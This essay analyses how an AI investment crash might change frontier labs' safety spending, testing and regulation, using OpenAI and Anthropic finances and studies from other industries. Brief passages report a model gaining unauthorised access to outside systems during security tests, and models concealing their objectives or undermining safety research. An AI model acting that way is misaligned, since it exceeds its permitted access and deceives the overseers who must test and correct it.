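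Public money would also go to different work. A government might pay to test whether models can help with cyberattacks, but it has less reason to fund groups that campaign for stricter limits on AI than its own or criticise its military use of AI. Those groups depend most on private donors. Even the 2009 stimulus, which Congress passed unusually quickly, came five months after Lehman Brothers failed. A small research group that misses a grant instalment may not be able to pay its staff for that long.

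## What a crash would do to the conduct of AI labs

Frontier labs mostly decide for themselves how much to spend on safety and how long to test a model before releasing it. A crash would leave them with less money for testing and more reason to release products quickly. It would also slow the development of more capable models, which are the main reason for the testing. Which effect is larger would depend partly on how much each lab needs outside money.

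### How much new money OpenAI and Anthropic need

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the company lost $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion in all of 2025. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, roughly 80% more than it had forecast earlier, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). It expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples to $105 billion.

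Investors have become less willing to cover the gap. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). At the rate OpenAI is expected to burn cash next year, $11 billion would last a little over three months. It also has money from earlier rounds, so it wouldn't run out at once. But it has no credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027.

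Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. In the third quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company blames the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its stock-market listing raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Dina gives a total of more than $100 billion.

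| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Computing | $856 billion planned | $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing |
| Latest fundraising | $11 billion secured of a $20 billion target | At least $81 billion from the listing |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion sought | About $1.4 trillion on the stock market |

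OpenAI's computing figure is a plan that it showed investors in July, up from about $600 billion in February, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's, by contrast, consists of signed purchase agreements and leases. About $69.8 billion of it falls due in the year to September 2027, and nearly half of the total by the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026). Agreements worth about $214 billion are conditional or allow Anthropic to withdraw.

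Suppose a slump cut Anthropic's revenue to half its third-quarter pace, or $34 billion a year, and the company still had to honour every commitment. The $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit it had at the end of September, plus the $81.3 billion from the listing, would cover the gap between revenue and commitments until about early 2030, not counting wages and other costs. A slump that Anthropic could wait out might therefore force OpenAI to change its plans.

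Anthropic's shares have already been volatile. They closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but the company's valuation is now about a fifth below that close and slightly below the $1.5 trillion at which it listed.

A lab short of money could save a great deal by training fewer new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But Anthropic owes much of its future computing bill whether or not it uses the computers, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. If it stopped training and a rival did not, it could lose its customers and still have to pay for the computers.

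### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a prospectus listing the risks. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages and includes the possibility that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is not a forecast. But several of the risks would be harder to manage with less money.

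Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. A model pursuing unintended goals could undermine that work or interfere with the training of later models. Anthropic also warns that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe. Staff cuts after a crash would give the company a reason to rely on its models even more.

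A crash could make it harder for AI labs to cut off customers who break their rules, because fewer new customers would be waiting to replace them. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

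Anthropic also fears losing employees who joined for its safety mission if they conclude that the company is not living up to its values. In a slump, these employees would have fewer other jobs to go to and their shares would be worth less, so some might stay and keep quiet.

The amended filing of 2 November added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set for itself. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the definition, based on what it expects from future models. This triggers extra safety requirements, so Anthropic has taken on new safety work while technology shares are falling.

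Shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic drop this work. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the general votes. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, chooses most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors can still influence the company by refusing to buy new shares, but Anthropic needs new money much less than OpenAI does.

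### Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Economists have studied whether companies cut safety when money is short, mostly in industries where officials count the injuries.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked injury records from individual American workplaces to their parent companies' accounts. Injury rates were higher when a company had more debt. Because dangerous industries might borrow more, the paper also examined events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad. Injuries fell when cash increased and rose when it dropped. Companies with higher injury rates were also worth less, so spending less on safety probably hurt even shareholders.

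Airlines show a similar pattern. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits went on to have more accidents and incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller carriers. Fatal accidents are rare, so the study needed three decades of data and included lesser incidents. Only a handful of frontier AI labs exist, and they have been around for about ten years, so nobody could run a comparable test on them.

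*Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) found, using American factories' reports of their toxic emissions, that companies released more when they had more trouble raising money, and that easing the constraint reduced emissions. The effect was larger where regulators enforced the law weakly and where outsiders watched less closely. Companies seem to weigh the cost of cleaning up against the chance of being caught, which makes regulation especially important in a slump.

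Debt does not always make companies less careful. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after investment funds bought listed American companies, although such purchases usually add a lot of debt. One explanation is that the new owners freed managers from pressure to meet quarterly profit forecasts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) supports this explanation, as it found more injuries at companies that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts than at those that missed or comfortably beat them. Anthropic has faced this kind of pressure since it listed.

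### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies cut some of their safety staff when their shares fell in 2022. That September, Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which examined the possible harms of new products. Twitter cut its machine-learning ethics team and many trust-and-safety staff after Elon Musk bought the company in October, in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of debt. Microsoft laid off the rest of its ethics and society team in early 2023. The team had about 30 people at its largest and about seven after an earlier reorganisation.

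These cuts are weak evidence of how companies behave when money is short. Twitter had a new owner with different views on moderation. Microsoft was highly profitable, and it agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI within weeks of the layoffs. Even at $500,000 a person, a team of 30 would have cost $15 million a year, which is trivial for Microsoft. The company also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's AI rules.

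The episode suggests that managers choose what to protect when they have to announce savings, and that a small team with no product of its own is easy to cut. Microsoft was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products at the time, so competition may have hurt the team more than the fall in share prices did.

### Why AI labs might behave differently

Some safety research helps a lab make money, because a model that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests is easier to sell to a bank or a hospital. A lab in financial trouble would probably keep this work and cut research into dangers that customers don't notice, such as whether a future model might deceive its testers. It might also shorten the tests that delay a release.

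Safety teams cost much less than computing, so cutting them would not rescue a lab with a $40 billion shortfall. The time that safety tests take matters more, because delaying a model could easily cost more than the tests themselves. At OpenAI's expected 2027 revenue of $105 billion, a month's delay to all its sales would cost almost $9 billion, though delaying one model would cost far less because customers would keep using the old one.

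The largest difference between airlines and AI labs is the size of the harm they could cause. An airline that crashes a plane can usually pay for the damage with its insurers' help. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. When the harm exceeds what a company is worth, the company can't pay for all of it, and the less it is worth, the less it can pay.

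Suppose a $50 million test would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.01 percentage points. The test is worth running because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. A lab worth $1.4 trillion that expected to pay for the accident would run it out of self-interest alone. If the lab's value fell by 70% to $420 billion, it could lose at most $420 billion, so the test would save it only $42 million in expected losses. A lab that cared only about its shareholders would skip the test. The example assumes that courts would make the lab pay, which is doubtful, and that its managers think only of money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects.

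### How much a slump would slow AI

A shortage of money would also mean smaller models and fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on AI progress, which it measures by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks AI can complete. The length of these tasks grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, as did the computing power used for training. In the paper's model, better software also depends on computing power because it comes from experiments, so if the growth of computing power halves, progress halves too.

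They then replaced the steady growth with OpenAI's own projection at the time, in which computing grew more slowly in later years. With that projection, AI that could complete one-month tasks 80% of the time arrived seven years later than the old trend implied. This estimate is for a long slowdown, so a crash followed by a recovery would cause a shorter delay.

The next table shows a rough calculation for such a crash. It assumes that the computing power used to train the largest models normally quadruples each year, and that better software triples what a given amount of computing can do each year. Both rates are close to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The calculation also assumes that chips give 40% more computing per dollar each year, and that the slump lasts two years, after which the old growth rates return.

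| Spending on the largest models | Delay if software keeps improving as before | Delay if software slows with computing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat for two years | 10 months | 18 months |
| Halves, then stays flat | 13 months | 24 months |

The delays could be shorter, because a slump would also lower computing rents, so each dollar would buy more computing than the table assumes. AI's growing role in its own development could also shorten them. Whitfill and his co-authors rule out AI that speeds up its own progress without extra computing. Anthropic now expects its models to accelerate research dramatically, which makes a seven-year delay much less likely than it seemed in 2025.

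Even one extra year would help regulators. Illinois will require independent audits of large labs from 2028. A slump that began in 2027 could delay new models, giving auditors a year or two of practice before they had to assess them. The delay would also give safety researchers more time to study existing models, if someone kept paying them.

A shortage of outside money after a crash might make OpenAI fall behind without slowing the leaders much, because Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits. A lab that is falling behind has a strong reason to take risks, because its shareholders gain most of the benefit if a hasty release succeeds and lose little more if it fails.

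### Who would use the spare computers

Data centres would still exist after a crash, and their owners would rent them out for whatever they could get. The Information has already reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Renting 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days would have cost about $173 million at the early-2023 price of $8 an hour per chip. The same rental costs $43 million at $2 an hour and would cost $22 million at $1.

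If a crash made computing cheap, universities and safety groups could afford experiments that only large labs can run now. Developers with no safety staff could also afford them, as could anyone who wanted to remove the safeguards from an openly available model. Training one of today's best models takes far more than 10,000 older chips, so cheap computing would mostly help followers match what the leaders could do a few years earlier.

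Governments can intervene when a bankrupt company is sold. Global Crossing, a fibre company that went bankrupt in 2002, had listed assets of about $22 billion, but two Asian companies agreed to buy most of the business for $250 million. One of them, Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, withdrew after American security officials objected, and the other, from Singapore, completed the purchase. Governments would find it easier to block the sale of a data centre than to control who rents computing time there.

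### Mergers and state control

A lab that can't raise money may sell itself to a company that can. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than a year later Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. If a crash caused more deals like this, fewer labs would be racing each other, but also fewer companies would control the technology, and buyers would not have to keep a lab's safety rules.

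A government rescue is the other possibility. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She quickly withdrew the remark, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no bailout and that other labs would replace any that failed. He said this while investors were still eager, and the promise would probably be harder to keep in a crash because labs now matter to the armed forces and to many businesses. Labs that expect a rescue have less reason to avoid risk.

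The government could also take a lab by force. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Constitution lets the government seize private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually base this on market value, so a crash would make seizure cheaper. Buying all of Anthropic would cost about $1.4 trillion at today's price and $420 billion after a 70% fall. The government might instead try to seize only the founders' controlling share and pay very little, because that share has no right to profits, although the founders would surely argue that control of the company is valuable.

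State control could make a lab more cautious or less. Officials would not need quarterly profits and could order more testing, but they could also demand uses the lab would otherwise refuse. Anthropic is already in a dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic can afford to continue the dispute, but a lab that needed public money to survive probably could not refuse the same demand.

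### The case that booms are worse for safety

Having plenty of money now has not made the labs slow down. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. According to Mowshowitz, the company will not unilaterally slow its development of frontier models, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If he is right, the prospect of selling shares at a high price may already have made the company less open about the risks.

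A boom also commits labs to growing. Anthropic told investors that to pay for its computing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Each new contract makes it more expensive to delay a model later, so a lab can lose some of its freedom to be careful while money is still plentiful. Speaking up for safety can also hurt a lab politically. Anthropic warns that its positions could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

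Investors may check less carefully in good times. In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (2010), Wang, Winton and Yu found that companies going public were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, except when optimism was extreme. Fraud differs from careless testing, but both are easier when there is little scrutiny.

Reported workplace accidents tend to rise in booms and fall in recessions, which seems to contradict the findings on financial pressure, but part of the fall is underreporting. *Recessions Are Bad for Workplace Safety* (Boone et al., 2011) used Austrian records and found that workers who reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs later, and that workers reported fewer moderate accidents when they thought layoffs were likely. Likewise, if a struggling lab reports few incidents in a year, its staff may be staying silent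 to protect their jobs.

A boom gives labs the means to test carefully but also makes delay expensive. The studies of injuries, accidents and pollution suggest that a sudden shortage of money would make individual labs less careful, and they are better evidence than the impressions that support the opposite view. But they measure harm per worker, per flight or per factory, so they don't show what happens when a slump also slows the growth of the hazard itself. For AI, that slowdown might matter more than any loss of care at individual labs.

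### Laws that apply in booms and slumps

State laws limit how much safety work a lab can cut. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, and its independent audit requirement begins a year later.

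The fines are too small to matter much to a large lab. New York can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation, and Anthropic took in that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter. The laws probably work mainly through publicity, because a lab that breaks its own published framework may lose customers and face lawsuits. A listed company's false statement about safety can also mislead shareholders.

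No state sets how much a lab must spend on safety or bans a release for too little testing. A lab could weaken its safety framework in a slump, publish the weaker version and still comply. Given the Austrian evidence, whistleblower protection matters most here, because workers who fear layoffs are the least likely to speak up.

The New York and California rules on frameworks also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that rented cheap computers after a crash could train a powerful model while earning less than that. A lab that had lost most of its customers could also fall below the threshold, just when it had the most reason to cut corners.
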